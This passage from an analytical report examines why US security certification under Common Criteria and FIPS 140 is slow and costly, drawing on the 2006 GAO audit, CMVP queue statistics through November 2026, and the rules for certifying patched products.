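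A router's encryption keys are only as unpredictable as the physical source of randomness behind them, so the laboratory needs a description of that source and a large sample of its raw output. The source is often in a licensed chip whose maker will not explain how the source works. Small devices may not have room to store the sample, and Patel describes scripts that move the data off the device in pieces. The vendor must also demonstrate that the router destroys keys it no longer needs. This is hard with flash memory, which spreads data across the chip to reduce wear and may leave a copy behind. NIAP issued one ruling on the problem in 2015 and another in 2016.

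A vendor can prepare for these demands, and Patel recommends starting with the random numbers. But the answers often have to come from a chip supplier or a library's maintainers, who have no stake in the certificate, so hiring more laboratory staff would not get them sooner.

#### What the tests miss

Class E6 concerns tests that cover less of the product than a reader of the certificate would assume. Testing the router as a server is easy, because the evaluator controls the machine that connects to it. Testing it as a client is harder, because the router must start the connection with the settings she wants, and it may offer no way to do so. Patel recalls copying test tools onto devices to get around this. Some failures, such as a fault in the source of randomness, may be impossible to trigger from outside, so the evaluator uses a special build from the vendor and tests something slightly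 different from the product on sale.

The prescribed tests also check one requirement at a time. They would not catch a router that passes the tests for resuming old sessions and for rejecting revoked certificates, but resumes a session whose certificate has since been revoked.

### Searching for vulnerabilities

The search for vulnerabilities is the exception in Patel's taxonomy because it rarely causes delays. Under the US profiles, the evaluator searches public sources for known flaws and tries them on the product, assuming an attacker with limited time, ordinary equipment and public knowledge. She can look up the known flaws of an outdated library only if she knows that the router contains it. No one can write instructions for finding a flaw that nobody has reported, so how thoroughly she searches depends on her skill and the time left.

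Patel's class E7 therefore covers shallow work. If a scheme shortened its deadlines, laboratories would probably cut back this step first, since they can do so without skipping any required test. Deeper work would help against attacks that take little effort, but it offers no guarantee. Laboratories had tested chips against capable attackers and certified them at high levels before researchers discovered ROCA, a flaw in how the chips generated encryption keys. Patel admits that this class is furthest from his own work.

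### The scheme's review

Patel watched evaluations from the laboratory. His taxonomy has no class for time spent waiting for the scheme's reviewers, whom NIAP calls validators, so it doesn't show how much of the delay is due to the scheme.

GAO's audit found that NIAP lost about four government validators and six contractors in fiscal year 2005. NIAP's director said that many were close to retirement and that the job did not appeal to recent graduates. A new validator took 12 to 24 months to become proficient. Five to seven products entered evaluation each month, and 142 were under way in February 2006. At that rate, 142 products take 20 to 28 months to enter. GAO says intake was rising, so some of them must have been in evaluation for at least 20 months. GAO does not say how many were waiting for a validator and how many for their own vendor. It warned that a backlog could develop, and NIAP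 planned to seek a law that would let it charge for reviews and hire more staff.

The scheme issues the certificate when the validators are satisfied. The certificate does not show which requirements the laboratory tested thoroughly and which it could barely test.

### What the 2006 audit found

GAO worked on the audit from May 2005 to February 2006. It sent a questionnaire to 24 federal agencies, all of which replied, and interviewed officials, laboratories, two industry associations and a selection of vendors. It chose well-known vendors of varying size, so their experience may not be typical of less prominent companies. GAO read the documents that agencies sent to support their answers but did not verify the answers.

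GAO charted the time and cost ranges that laboratories reported for EAL2, EAL3 and EAL4 evaluations, on scales that end at 25 months and $350,000. In a 2004 article quoted in Adam Shostack's *Common Criteria*, a NIAP official named Schaffer put an EAL2 evaluation at four to six months and $100,000 to $170,000, and an EAL4 evaluation at one to two years and $300,000 to $750,000. *The Common Criteria* (Jackson, 2007) mentions studies that give two years and $250,000 as typical. GAO notes that the price depends on the laboratory, on how much the vendor includes in the Security Target and on whether a few modules or many carry out the product's security functions.

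The best-known complaint about obsolescence came from Daniel Kent, who directed systems engineering for Cisco's sales to the US government. He said products could be obsolete by the time they were approved. He thought certification should take six months at most but said 10 to 18 months was common. Route Fifty's *GAO*, a news story about the audit, reported both his complaint and an estimate from Helmut Kurth, who directed an accredited laboratory, that testing could take as little as two to four weeks.

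Both men could be right, because Kurth was talking about testing and Kent about the whole process. Kent's range fits the other estimates if he counted from the decision to seek a certificate, as vendors usually did. Six months of document writing plus Schaffer's four to six months for EAL2 makes 10 to 12 months, and the same six months plus a one-year EAL4 evaluation makes 18. On these figures, about half the wait for an EAL2 certificate had passed before the laboratory began, and a faster laboratory or scheme could not have shortened that half.

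Kent's employer and Symantec would both have gained from a cheaper process. Higaki, Symantec's product certification director, said that buyers often had to choose between an outdated evaluated product and a current unevaluated one. The agencies' answers are stronger evidence because agencies did not pay the laboratories. Besides the ten complaints about old versions, seven of the 18 agencies that had bought evaluated products said that the list lacked ones they needed. Still, 15 of the 18 reported some benefit, and 11 said that the list had helped them decide what to buy. An out-of-date list was evidently a common nuisance, though GAO did not ask how far behind the listed versions were.

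#### No measure of effectiveness

GAO also found that NIAP could not show whether its evaluations worked. NIAP had not collected and analysed data on the flaws that laboratories found or the fixes that vendors made, and its officials said that nondisclosure agreements between vendors and laboratories prevented this. The officials estimated that laboratories found software flaws in nearly every product and that an evaluation led to two or three fixes on average. Six of the seven vendors that GAO visited said that evaluation had improved how they developed products.

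Schaffer had been more specific in 2004, saying that evaluation had removed exploitable flaws from 30 percent of products and had added or extended security features in about 40 percent. She also said that every product evaluated so far had been approved. A perfect pass rate could mean that vendors fixed whatever the laboratories found, that vendors withdrew the features that failed, or that the laboratories were lenient. GAO recommended that NIAP consider publishing summary figures on findings and fixes, which would have helped to distinguish between these explanations.

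The Defense Department accepted that recommendation. It said that NIAP had begun to gather figures, at first by informally asking the laboratories for numbers to use in presentations, and was now preparing a detailed report form for the end of each evaluation. The department's stated goal was to demonstrate that evaluations "provide value", which gave NIAP little reason to look for evidence that they don't.

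### Replies from the scheme and a laboratory

Schaffer dismissed complaints about cost and delay as coming from people without first-hand knowledge of the testing, and said that both depended more on the commercial market than on the process. That description does not fit Kent or Higaki, whose companies had been through the testing. Dale was more conciliatory. She called the length of evaluations "a huge problem", and said that NIAP now let vendors submit only the changes in a new release. She also told Route Fifty that NIAP had narrowed the range of products it could evaluate after NIST moved its people to other work. The Defense Department said it had not expanded the training that GAO had recommended for vendors because it lacked money and staff.

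Kurth's laboratory, atsec (2006), accepted GAO's criticisms but argued that participants could deal with most of them under the existing rules. Vendors could develop and evaluate a product in parallel, or start at a low level and build on the results later. Laboratories could save validators' time by submitting better work. The company sells evaluations, so it had an interest in defending them, but its proposals are practical. Its main one, parallel evaluation, conflicted with Dale's preference for finished products.

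John Pescatore, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, thought GAO was wrong to stress training. He told Route Fifty that large vendors already knew the process and could afford to spend millions on it, while companies with sales of $10 million to $50 million needed lower prices or subsidies. The price affects the quality of the list as well as fairness, since a newer or better product from a small company may never appear on it.

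### Who pays the laboratory

A vendor chooses its laboratory and pays it, while the agency that relies on the result has no say in either. Patel bases his account of this problem on two papers. Ross Anderson and Shailendra Fuloria argued in 2009 that certification is a market in which one side knows much more than the other. A buyer sees the same certificate whether the laboratory was thorough or superficial. The vendor therefore gains little by paying for a thorough examination, and a laboratory that insists on one risks losing customers to less thorough competitors.

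Steven Murdoch, Mike Bond and Anderson extended the argument in 2012 with the case of a PIN-entry device, the terminal where shoppers type their payment card code. Patel describes the device as certified, but an attacker could defeat it by cutting a small hole in the case and hooking a paperclip onto an internal communication line. The people who relied on the device could not see the certification report, so they could not judge how hard the evaluators had tried.

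The case shows that an evaluation can miss a very cheap attack. It does not show that the laboratory missed it because the vendor was paying, since a laboratory paid by the buyer might also have failed to think of a paperclip. Shapiro gave more direct testimony, telling Route Fifty that vendors were bargaining with evaluators and "walking down the street to a second evaluator" if the first refused them. He insisted that people had observed this, but gave no names or numbers. Paller added that some foreign laboratories were doing very well because they were easier than American ones. If he was right, the easiest laboratory in any member country set the standard for all of them, because each country accepted the others' certificates.

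Accreditation and the scheme's review are meant to prevent this. They work best where the rules specify exactly what the laboratory must do, because a validator can check whether it ran a prescribed test. Checking whether an evaluator could have thought of another attack is much harder. Patel therefore expects commercial pressure to do the most harm in the search for vulnerabilities. Shapiro proposed publishing all the evidence, including the source code, so that customers could check the result. He conceded that this would not suit proprietary software, which was most of what the government bought.

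Laboratories paid by vendors compete for customers, so they have a strong incentive to finish quickly. The Orange Book's government evaluators did not have this incentive. A scheme that didn't let vendors choose their laboratory would reduce the pressure to be lenient, but also the pressure to be fast.

### From assurance levels to exact conformance

NIAP changed what vendors can negotiate when it replaced EALs with exact conformance. In 2006 a vendor could withdraw a flawed security feature from the evaluation, but now it cannot withdraw anything that the profile makes mandatory. Vendors also know every test in advance, and buyers can compare two firewalls because both met the same requirements. The 2022 revision of Common Criteria added exact conformance to the international standard, although much of the world still uses EALs.

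This approach gives up graded levels of evaluation. A vendor that wants a harder examination than the profile prescribes has to buy it separately, and the certificate will not reflect it. Nearly half of the 186 products in Route Fifty's count had been evaluated at EAL2, and their buyers probably lost little, since the profiles prescribe detailed tests that EAL2 left to the vendor's own plan. The loss is clearer for the 53 products at EAL4, where the laboratory also examined the design, although it searched only for obvious vulnerabilities. Buyers who need products that can withstand capable attackers lost the most, but only five of the products had been evaluated above EAL4.

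NIAP reasoned similarly in 2014 when it decided against broad evaluations of operating systems. Operating systems are large and change constantly, so a narrower evaluation saves a great deal of work, but it leaves most of the system unexamined, even though other products run on it.

It is less clear that the reform made evaluation fast. Patel wrote in 2026 that evaluations still routinely take months to years and cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. His figures cover Common Criteria as a whole and do not separate the US scheme from those of countries that kept EALs. But several of the delays he lists occur under exact conformance, which is partly responsible for one of them, the wait for new firmware when a product lacks a mandatory feature. The rule also works only if a suitable profile exists. In 2004 NIAP wanted profiles for a range of environments but lacked the resources to write them.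 Patel gives the example of a program that runs on someone else's computer, although the profile its vendor has chosen assumes a self-contained appliance. Rewording the Security Target cannot fix that mismatch.

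## Waiting for a FIPS 140 certificate

The branch-office router needs NIST certificates for its encryption algorithms and a FIPS 140 certificate for its whole cryptographic module, which has to wait in a separate queue. Outsiders can work out how long a module has waited because sec-certs keeps dated copies of the CMVP's list of modules in process.

### What the laboratory tests

The vendor first defines the boundary of the module, which may be a chip, a plug-in card or a software library. Modules in process in November 2026 included Apple's corecrypto library, Samsung solid-state drives and a Pitney Bowes security device for postage. According to 808bits' *FIPS 140-3 is not a security guarantee, and auditors know it* (2026), the certificate confirms that the module uses approved algorithms that work correctly, can erase its keys, and tests itself when it powers up.

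The vendor also chooses one of four security levels. Level 1 is the basic level, which Apple seeks for its software modules. A Level 2 module must also show evidence of tampering and make operators log in under a defined role, according to WinMagic (2026), which sells disk encryption. A Level 3 module needs strong protection against physical tampering and must check each operator's identity, according to Crypto4A (2026). A Level 4 module must also detect attempts to break into its casing, erase its keys in response, and withstand abnormal temperatures and voltages.

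Higher levels cost more to review. NIST's *2016-2014 Notices* list a government fee for a new module of $4,250 at Level 1 and $11,000 at Level 4, with a surcharge when a report was complex or poor enough to need extra time. The laboratory charged separately.

Each algorithm needs its own certificate before the module's certificate can list it as approved, but NIST warned vendors in 2008 that algorithm certificates alone did not satisfy FIPS 140-2. The source of random numbers also has a separate review. Geomys is taking a module for the Go programming language through validation, and its *Go and FIPS 140 November update* (2025) describes this step. Geomys' laboratory accepted the samples of random output only after asking for another 300 million for a new test.

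### From the laboratory to the certificate

Once the laboratory has a contract, the module and the documents, it runs the prescribed tests. It then sends the CMVP its report and a signed letter recommending validation. The table lists the states a submission passes through from there, as defined in NIST's *Modules In Process*. The last column shows how many of the 172 modules named on NIST's list of 30 November 2026 were in each state. Another nine were in process but unnamed, since vendors and laboratories can choose not to appear.

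| State | What happens | Who must act | Modules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost Recovery | NIST collects the review fee | NIST's billing office and the laboratory | 3 |
| Pending Resubmission | The laboratory answers comments from a quick first check | Laboratory | 13 |
| Pending Review | The submission waits for a free reviewer | CMVP | 13 |
| Review | Reviewers read the documents and collect their comments | CMVP | 69 |
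| Comment Resolution – Lab | The laboratory replies, with new tests or documents if necessary | Laboratory | 52 |
| Comment Resolution – CMVP | Reviewers check the replies | CMVP | 19 |
| Finalization | Both sides make a last check, and the CMVP assigns a certificate number | CMVP and laboratory | 3 |

Comments can go back and forth several times, and a problem at the last check reopens the discussion.

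The vendor controls when it starts, which laboratory it hires and how good its documents are. It also influences how quickly the laboratory can answer comments, because some answers require the vendor to rewrite a document or change the module. It does not control when a reviewer becomes free or how many comments the reviewers make. On 30 November, 101 of the 172 modules were waiting for the CMVP to act and 65 were waiting for a laboratory.

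Nine of the 13 listed modules waiting for a reviewer had been waiting for about a month or less. The other four, all drives from SK hynix, had been waiting since 2025. The reason isn't listed, but an unpaid fee would keep a module in that state. The longest wait in Review was four months. Some modules had been with their laboratories for longer, including one for Cisco's 8800 routers that had needed a reply since 29 January. By late 2026, a vendor with a slow laboratory or a hard question to answer could lose more time at the laboratory stage than in the queue for a reviewer.

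### How the backlog grew and shrank

NIST posted its backlog notice on its website in September 2020, five days before the CMVP began accepting FIPS 140-3 submissions, so the new standard cannot have caused the original backlog. The notice was still up in June 2022. In it, NIST encouraged agencies to use modules that already had certificates, which in practice meant recommending older products while newer ones waited.

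The first detailed waiting times come from *Resolution on the CMVP's FIPS 140 Queue*, a page by Corsec, a consultancy that helps vendors obtain certificates. Corsec took the figures from a project that monitored the CMVP's lists, but did not explain how the project calculated them. Between October 2023 and May 2024, waits under FIPS 140-2 stayed at about 400 days, while waits under FIPS 140-3 rose from 647 days to 728. By May 2024, only 19 FIPS 140-3 modules had completed validation.

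A 2016 rule shows that NIST had intended much shorter waits. From January 2018, the CMVP was to drop any module that had not received a certificate within two years of submission, and the vendor would have to start again and pay a new fee. By May 2024, the reported wait for FIPS 140-3 was two days short of that limit, so strict enforcement would have thrown out many ordinary submissions.

Lawlor (2025), from the testing company Lightship Security, reported at an OpenSSL conference that 236 modules were in process and that only seven validations had been issued in August and September 2025. He estimated that the whole program had about 15 people. The CMVP was then aiming for a six-month queue by the end of 2025 and no queue by the middle of 2026. sec-certs' *FIPS 140 MIP snapshot* (2026) recorded 244 modules in late July, and more than 30 of them were still waiting for a reviewer, so the CMVP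 missed the second target. The list then shrank quickly.

| Date | Modules in process | Reported wait | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | – | 396 days (FIPS 140-2), 647 days (FIPS 140-3) | Corsec |
| May 2024 | – | 393 days (FIPS 140-2), 728 days (FIPS 140-3) | Corsec |
| 24 September 2025 | 236 | – | Lawlor |
| 24 July 2026 | 244 | – | sec-certs |
| 10 August 2026 | 217 | – | sec-certs |
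| 6 September 2026 | 201 | – | sec-certs |
| 30 November 2026 | 181 | – | NIST |

The number of modules in laboratory testing changed less. Lawlor counted 243 in September 2025, and NIST listed 226 on 28 November 2026. The fall in the CMVP's list therefore doesn't seem to come from vendors losing interest.

The histories of individual modules show which part of the wait got shorter. An Intel network module that appeared on the list in June 2025 took 341 days to reach the final check, and sec-certs' *FIPS 140 MIP entry* for it shows that it spent 250 of them waiting for a reviewer. The review took 50 days, and the laboratory took 40 to reply. sec-certs also recorded that a security engine from Amazon Web Services spent 329 days waiting, then 48 days on everything else up to the final check. The government's queue caused most of the delay for both modules.

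A newer submission reached a reviewer much sooner, but the rounds of comments then took up most of the time. *CryptoComply 140-3 FIPS Provider with PQC Submitted to CMVP* (Archer, 2026) announced that SafeLogic, which sells validated encryption software, had submitted a module on 19 May 2026. The module was under review by 24 July, about two months later. On 30 November, 195 days after submission, reviewers were still checking the laboratory's replies.

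Even the shorter process can be too slow for software released yearly. Apple's modules for its OS 26 systems were waiting for a reviewer in late July 2026 and still had no certificate on 30 November. Their successors for OS 27 had entered laboratory testing in October. Some delays start before the CMVP is involved. Microsoft's encryption library for Windows 11 version 23H2, released in the second half of 2023, went on the laboratory testing list only in April 2025 and was still there in November 2026. The CMVP had not yet received a report, so all of that delay was due to Microsoft and its laboratory.

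### Estimating the wait

A vendor that wants to know how long its module will take can divide the number of modules in process by the number of certificates the CMVP issues each month. Certificate numbers give a rough monthly figure. EnQuanta (2026) received number 5312 on 5 June 2026. Number 5450 went to Thales Trusted Cyber Technologies for its Luna T7 module, as reported in ExecutiveBiz's *Thales TCT Luna T-Series HSMs Secure FIPS 140-3 Validation* at the end of July. Luna T7 was still in comment resolution on 24 July, so the CMVP must have issued its certificate in the last week of the month. That makes 138 certificates in a little over 50 days, or about 80 a month:

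244 modules ÷ 80 certificates a month ≈ 3 months

The estimate assumes that the CMVP numbers certificates consecutively, that one module leaves the list for each new certificate, that modules leave in roughly the order they arrived, and that the CMVP keeps issuing certificates at the same rate. The second assumption is doubtful because some submissions only update an existing certificate and leave the list without using a new number. The CMVP may therefore clear the list faster than estimated.

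Output does not stay the same. If Lawlor's seven validations covered two full months, dividing the 236 modules in September 2025 by 3.5 a month gives a wait of more than five years, yet the Intel module on the list at that time reached its final check the following May. Output seems to have slowed again after July. NIST's website had a page for certificate 5581 by 20 November, which implies at least 131 more certificates in just under four months, or about 34 a month. At that rate the 181 modules on the November list would take a little over five months. SafeLogic's module had already taken longer than either of the two 2026 estimates. For a vendor planning a release, the time recent modules took is a better guide than this calculation.

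### Interim certificates and lighter reviews

On 21 February 2024 the CMVP proposed interim validation, which it first called provisional validation, citing "the issues caused by the queue length". Only modules submitted before 1 January 2024 were eligible. The CMVP initially planned to issue one-year certificates and to require almost every vendor to convert its report to a new machine-readable format. After vendors and laboratories objected, it extended the term to two years and dropped the conversion requirement. It began issuing interim certificates in June 2024, handling requests in the order the modules had joined the queue.

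An interim certificate lasted two years instead of the usual five, unless the vendor made a further submission to get the other three. According to Corsec, vendors also had no guarantee that agencies would accept an interim certificate, and could make only certain kinds of change to the module under it, including fixes for published vulnerabilities. The CMVP scrutinised the laboratories' reports less, an approach Corsec describes as "trust but verify", and so relied more on the judgement of companies that the vendors pay. To free up reviewers, the CMVP also cut back on other work, such as answering questions about a module's status.

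NIST and Lawlor disagree about whether interim validation worked. In April 2026 NIST credited it with having "greatly ramped up" the processing of submissions, while Lawlor said in 2025 that it had not significantly shortened timelines. Both could be right, since modules submitted after the January 2024 cut-off still had to wait for a full review. The Intel and Amazon modules joined the list more than a year after the cut-off and waited 250 and 329 days. Interim validation also postponed some of the work. The first two-year certificates ran out in June 2026, so any vendor that wanted to keep one had to return to the CMVP shortly before the deadline for replacing FIPS 140-2.

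The CMVP's next step was to review some modules less fully. Lawlor reported in October 2025 that it planned "focused reviews" for simpler cases such as Level 1 software. In less than a year, output rose from a handful of certificates a month to about 80. Lighter reviews probably account for much of the rise, since extra staff alone could hardly explain it and Lawlor described the program's resources as shrinking. The queue figures don't measure whether reviewers now miss more mistakes. Lawlor also described a smaller bottleneck during the October government shutdown. Reviewers kept working as essential staff, but the people who processed fees did not, and a module cannot move forward until NIST has received payment.

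### Automated testing

NIST has automated the algorithm tests through the Automated Cryptographic Validation Protocol (ACVP). A NIST server sends test inputs to the product, which returns its results, and the server compares them with the correct ones. SafeLogic used ACVP for the module it submitted in May 2026. Automating these tests loses little rigor, because an encryption algorithm has a correct output for every input and a computer can check thousands of them. Judging whether a seal would reveal tampering, or whether a document describes the module accurately, is much harder to automate. ACVP also could not have prevented the Intel module's 250-day wait, which came after the laboratory had finished testing.

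NIST has a newer project to automate more of the module's validation. NIST (2026) describes a set of tools that organizations could use to test their own products against FIPS 140-3 and report the results directly to the government. NIST's *New Publication* adds a draft guide to standard formats for test evidence and submissions, open for comment until 1 June 2026. If vendors ran the tests unsupervised, the government would lose the check that an outside laboratory provides.

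This project can't have done much to shorten the queue so far. atsec's *Updates on the Automated Cryptographic Module Validation Program at ICMC 2026* reports that NIST published the final version of a report on the project's status in September 2024 shortly before a conference in 2026. The next report, on its status in April 2025, was still a draft. The new report format has also been slow to help. Corsec complained in 2024 that it had bugs and had not yet produced a certificate, and two years later NIST still described the reduction in the backlog as yet to come.

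### Five years, then the Historical List

NIST announced in November 2015 that, from 1 February 2017, certificates would expire after five years. The active list still included modules validated under FIPS 140-1, which NIST had replaced in 2001. The CMVP moved these, along with every certificate last updated before February 2012, to a Historical List. Agencies were not to buy modules on that list, but an agency already using one could weigh the risk and decide whether to keep it. Agencies must stop using a module that has been revoked.

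Minor updates no longer restarted the five years, so a vendor could not keep an old module on the active list indefinitely with small changes. This protects buyers from very old products, but every module that stays on the list has to go back to the CMVP for more work, even if nobody has found anything wrong with it.

A module can come off the list for purchasers sooner if NIST retires an algorithm it uses. In January 2016 the CMVP removed modules with certain outdated random number generators. Modules waiting for review or under review had to meet the new rule to get a certificate, but the CMVP treated those at the final check as already validated. A long queue makes such disruption more likely, because the rules have more time to change before a module reaches the front. Vendors under the Orange Book complained about a similar problem, with interpretations that applied to evaluations already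 under way.

The change of standard also shortened the useful life of some recent certificates. All FIPS 140-2 certificates were due to leave the active list on the same day. A vendor that received one in May 2024, after a typical wait of about 13 months, could use it to sell products for new federal systems for only 28 months.

### The move on 21 September 2026

The remaining FIPS 140-2 certificates moved to the Historical List on 21 September 2026 (Ivezic, 2026, *FIPS 140-2 Sunset*). NIST had announced the date six years earlier, but for much of that time vendors could not get a replacement certificate quickly even if they applied early.

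NIST's overview of the program states the rule but not the number of certificates affected. In April 2026 it put the active list at over 1,000 modules under both standards combined, so the number moved was probably in the hundreds. Certificate numbers give a minimum for the replacements. WinMagic announced FIPS 140-3 certificates 5204 and 5214 in May, and Thales had number 5450 by the end of July. If the CMVP numbers certificates consecutively, it issued almost 250 in that range. Nearly all must have been for FIPS 140-3, the only standard on the July list of modules in process. The total available on 21 September was higher, because it also included earlier unexpired certificates and those issued in August and September.

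Other replacements were not ready. On 6 September, 201 modules were still in process. They included Microsoft's encryption library for the Windows kernel, which had reached the final check, and Fortinet's FortiOS 7.2/7.4 firewall software, which was waiting for its laboratory to answer comments. Both had left the in-process list by 30 November. Some of the 201 may have been updates to modules that already had FIPS 140-3 certificates, so 201 is not a count of products that agencies suddenly could not buy.

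From 22 September agencies building new systems had to choose modules with active FIPS 140-3 certificates; unexpired interim certificates counted. Agencies could keep FIPS 140-2 modules in existing systems, and NIST advised them to do so until replacements became available. The CMVP says agencies "should not include" Historical modules in new purchases, as quoted in Allison's *What the FIPS 140-2 sunset means for DoD contractors on Enterprise Linux*. Allison, who works for a Linux company with modules of its own in validation, warned defense contractors that relying on Historical certificates could count against them in an audit, with a new round of cybersecurity enforcement due on 10 November.

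The limit on new purchases gives vendors a strong reason to adopt the newer standard. It also meant that a vendor whose replacement module was still in the queue lost new federal business on 21 September, even if the government caused the delay and the old module had no known flaw.

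## Patching a certified product

When a vendor fixes a flaw in a certified product, each customer must use either the certified version or the fixed one until the scheme extends the certificate to cover the fix. Patel puts this problem in his class E9 and calls it a choice "between two goods".

Patel blames the practice of certifying a fixed version, not the vendor or the customer. Schemes have procedures for extending a certificate, but he observes that "maintenance moves at scheme speed while patches move at exploit speed." He adds that nobody has the job of checking whether a product in use still matches its certificate. If a vendor updates its software continuously, there may be no stable version to certify.

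### One flaw, day by day

In this example, a researcher finds that the cryptographic module in the branch-office router sometimes leaves a used key in memory, where an attacker can read it. The flaw receives a CVE, an entry in the public catalogue of known software vulnerabilities. The agency needs a Common Criteria certificate for the router and a FIPS 140 certificate for the module. The dates in the table are invented, but the steps follow the two schemes' rules.

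| Day | Vendor | Agency |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Learns that the researcher has published the flaw | Runs 200 routers on version 4.2, which is certified and vulnerable |
| 7 | Releases version 4.2.1, which fixes the flaw and has no certificate | Has to choose between the two versions |
| 10 | Sends the changed code to its laboratory | Tries out 4.2.1 on a few routers |
| 20 | Answers the laboratory's questions | Wants 40 more routers and finds only 4.2 on the certified lists |
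| 40 | Pays NIST's fee after the laboratory reports to the CMVP | Still has to choose |
| 75 | Receives an updated FIPS 140 certificate that names 4.2.1 | Learns that the module in 4.2 is no longer validated |
| 110 | Receives an extended Common Criteria certificate for 4.2.1 | Can run one version that has both certificates |

Publishing the flaw changes neither certificate, but NIST's *FIPS 140-3 Cryptographic Module Validation Program Management Manual* (2025) requires vendors to watch the public vulnerability database and deal with security-relevant flaws in their modules, both before and after validation. The CMVP may revoke the certificate of a vendor that doesn't.

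The vendor can release 4.2.1 on day 7 without waiting for approval, because the CMVP validates modules but does not control what vendors ship. An agency that installs the patch on day 8 closes the hole, but it is then encrypting its traffic with an unvalidated module.

On day 20, the only version the purchasing officer can buy with both certificates is 4.2, which has the published flaw. She could order it and ask her colleagues to install the patch when the routers arrive. That would satisfy a rule about what the agency buys, but the routers would no longer match their certificates once patched.

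When the CMVP approves a security-relevant fix for a CVE, as it does here on day 75, it replaces the earlier version on the certificate with the patched one and treats the earlier version as revoked. NIST allows exceptions if the vendor can show that instructions in the module's published security policy deal with the flaw. Otherwise, an agency that waited for approval in order to stay compliant is out of compliance until it has patched all 200 routers. As written, the rule has no grace period in which both versions count.

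It makes sense for the CMVP to stop vouching for a module with a known vulnerability. But the vendor triggers the removal by applying for approval of the fix, so a vendor whose customers patch slowly has a reason to delay applying.

Between days 75 and 110, no version has both certificates. The FIPS 140 certificate covers only the module in 4.2.1, and the Common Criteria certificate covers only 4.2. If the approval dates were different, the gap could be shorter or the Common Criteria approval could come first, but two schemes that work separately will rarely approve a fix on the same day.

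A real vendor's wait could be longer or shorter than the 35 days in the table between the laboratory's report and the new certificate. NIST's *FIPS Validation and Updates, Patches, and CVEs* (2016, last updated August 2026) describes the CMVP's review of such fixes as expedited but gives no number of days.

### Extending a rating or a certificate

Under the Orange Book, the Center handled new versions through the Rating Maintenance Phase. It trained some of the vendor's employees to analyse changes to the product, and reviewed their records instead of repeating the evaluation. This reduced the work for scarce government evaluators, but it relied on people whose employer wanted to keep the rating. It is hard to say how well the procedure kept ratings current. Schaefer's complaint about outdated versions may date from before it existed.

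Common Criteria's procedure, assurance continuity, divides changes into minor and major. The vendor writes an impact analysis report describing each change and its effect on the security claims. If the scheme agrees that the changes are minor, it publishes a short maintenance report and extends the certificate to the new version. After a major change, a laboratory has to evaluate the product again, though it can reuse earlier results for the parts that the change didn't affect.

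A security fix can be classified as a minor change, which may let the vendor avoid the laboratory. The classification therefore matters a great deal to the vendor, but outsiders cannot check it. The *sec-certs* study (Janovsky, Jancar and colleagues, 2023) points out that the analysis of each bug is in the impact report, which the schemes do not publish. A buyer can see that the scheme accepted the new version, but not its reasons for doing so.

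The European Union tried to settle the question in advance. Regulation 2024/482, which set up the EU's own Common Criteria scheme, lets a vendor have its patching process evaluated together with the product. The laboratory checks how the vendor develops and releases patches and how the product installs them. What happens to a later patch then depends on what it changes:

- If the patch affects only functions outside the evaluation boundary, the vendor reports it and the certificate stays as it is.
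- If the patch makes a minor change of a kind that the vendor and the scheme agreed on beforehand, the laboratory reviews it and the certification body decides on a new version of the certificate.
- If the patch fixes a confirmed vulnerability with critical effects on the product's security, the vendor may distribute it while the laboratory is still re-evaluating the product.

A major change that fixes a less serious flaw goes through the ordinary procedure. The EU rule is an improvement for the worst flaws, because a customer who installs an emergency patch is following a process that the scheme has already examined. But it doesn't speed up the re-evaluation, and it relies on the vendor to judge how serious a flaw is when the vendor wants to ship quickly. An agency's own purchasing and security rules still determine whether it may run the patched version until the re-evaluation is finished.

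Patel suggests cheaper measures that vendors could take under the existing rules. They could design products with patching in mind, state in the manual which updates preserve the evaluated configuration, and add a command that reports whether the product is still in it. He concedes that these measures would only make the drift visible. That would still help the agency with 200 routers, which could at least count how many had left the certified configuration.

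### Changing a validated cryptographic module

FIPS 140 has the most detailed rules for changes. NIST lists twelve types of submission, and an accredited laboratory has to process every one, even a correction to the vendor's contact details. The table shows the five that matter most for patches, with NIST's fees for 2026.

| Type of submission | When a vendor can use it | NIST's fee | New expiry date? | Must the module meet guidance issued since its validation? |
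|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor update | To correct contact details or wording, with no change to the code | None | No | No |
| Non-security-relevant change | To change code without affecting any FIPS 140-3 security requirement | $2,500 | No | No |
| CVE | To make security-relevant changes that fix a published vulnerability | $2,500 | No | Only the guidance on handling CVEs |
| Update | To make other security-relevant changes, below a limit of 30 percent | $5,500 | Yes | Yes |
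| Full submission | For a new module, or for changes too large for an update | $16,000–$19,000 | Yes | Yes |

The surcharge for a complex or poor report is $1,000 to $4,000, depending on the type, in addition to the laboratory's own fee.

#### The 30 percent limit

An earlier version of FIPS 140 had a limit of about 30 percent on security-relevant changes, and the limit still applies. The laboratory counts changes separately in five categories: the module's algorithms, its keys and other sensitive values, its approved services, its self-tests, and the security states it can enter. A vendor that exceeds the limit in any one category needs a full submission. In NIST's example, two of a module's ten approved services change, which is 20 percent, so the vendor can file an update. The CMVP can disagree with the laboratory's count and require a full submission.

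The limit is based on the number of items changed, regardless of how much code changes or how dangerous the change is. A vendor that alters one of a module's three self-tests has changed 33 percent and exceeds the limit, while a vendor that rewrites eight of a module's 30 services has changed 27 percent and stays below it. Small, simple modules are therefore more likely to need a full validation after a small change, even though they are easier to examine.

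#### The route for CVEs

For CVE fixes, NIST restricts the purpose of the change and sets no percentage limit. The laboratory must confirm that the vendor altered only what the fix required, which can include details such as the version number. It tests the requirements that the fix affects and runs a reduced set of standard tests. If the fix changes an encryption algorithm, the algorithm may also need a new certificate.

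A vendor that uses this route does not have to meet guidance published since it submitted the original module, except the guidance on CVEs. This removes one reason to delay a security fix.

Because a CVE submission cannot include other changes, a vendor that normally combines many fixes in one release cannot submit that release. It has to take the code as the CMVP validated it, perhaps years earlier, and add only the CVE fix. Its engineers then have to maintain the old code alongside the current product. Similarly, when a vendor has its module tested on another operating system, NIST does not let it include even ordinary bug fixes in that submission. To do both, the vendor has to file an update, which costs more and requires the module to meet all the newer guidance.

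It is less clear whether flaws without a CVE qualify for the expedited process. NIST's notice on patches extends the process to any "security relevant maintenance/bug fix", but the manual's rules for it mention only CVEs. Under a strict reading of the manual, a vendor that finds a security flaw in its own module would have to publish the flaw or pay for an update with the full set of regression tests. Publishing is better for customers who need to know about the flaw, but it is an odd condition for a quick review.

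#### What it costs to keep a certificate current

NIST charged nothing for the CVE route in October 2020, when FIPS 140-3 submissions were beginning, but raised the fee to $2,000 in January 2024 and $2,500 in January 2025. The equivalent route for FIPS 140-2 modules is still free, but those modules left the active list on 21 September 2026, so the free route no longer helps vendors sell for new federal systems.

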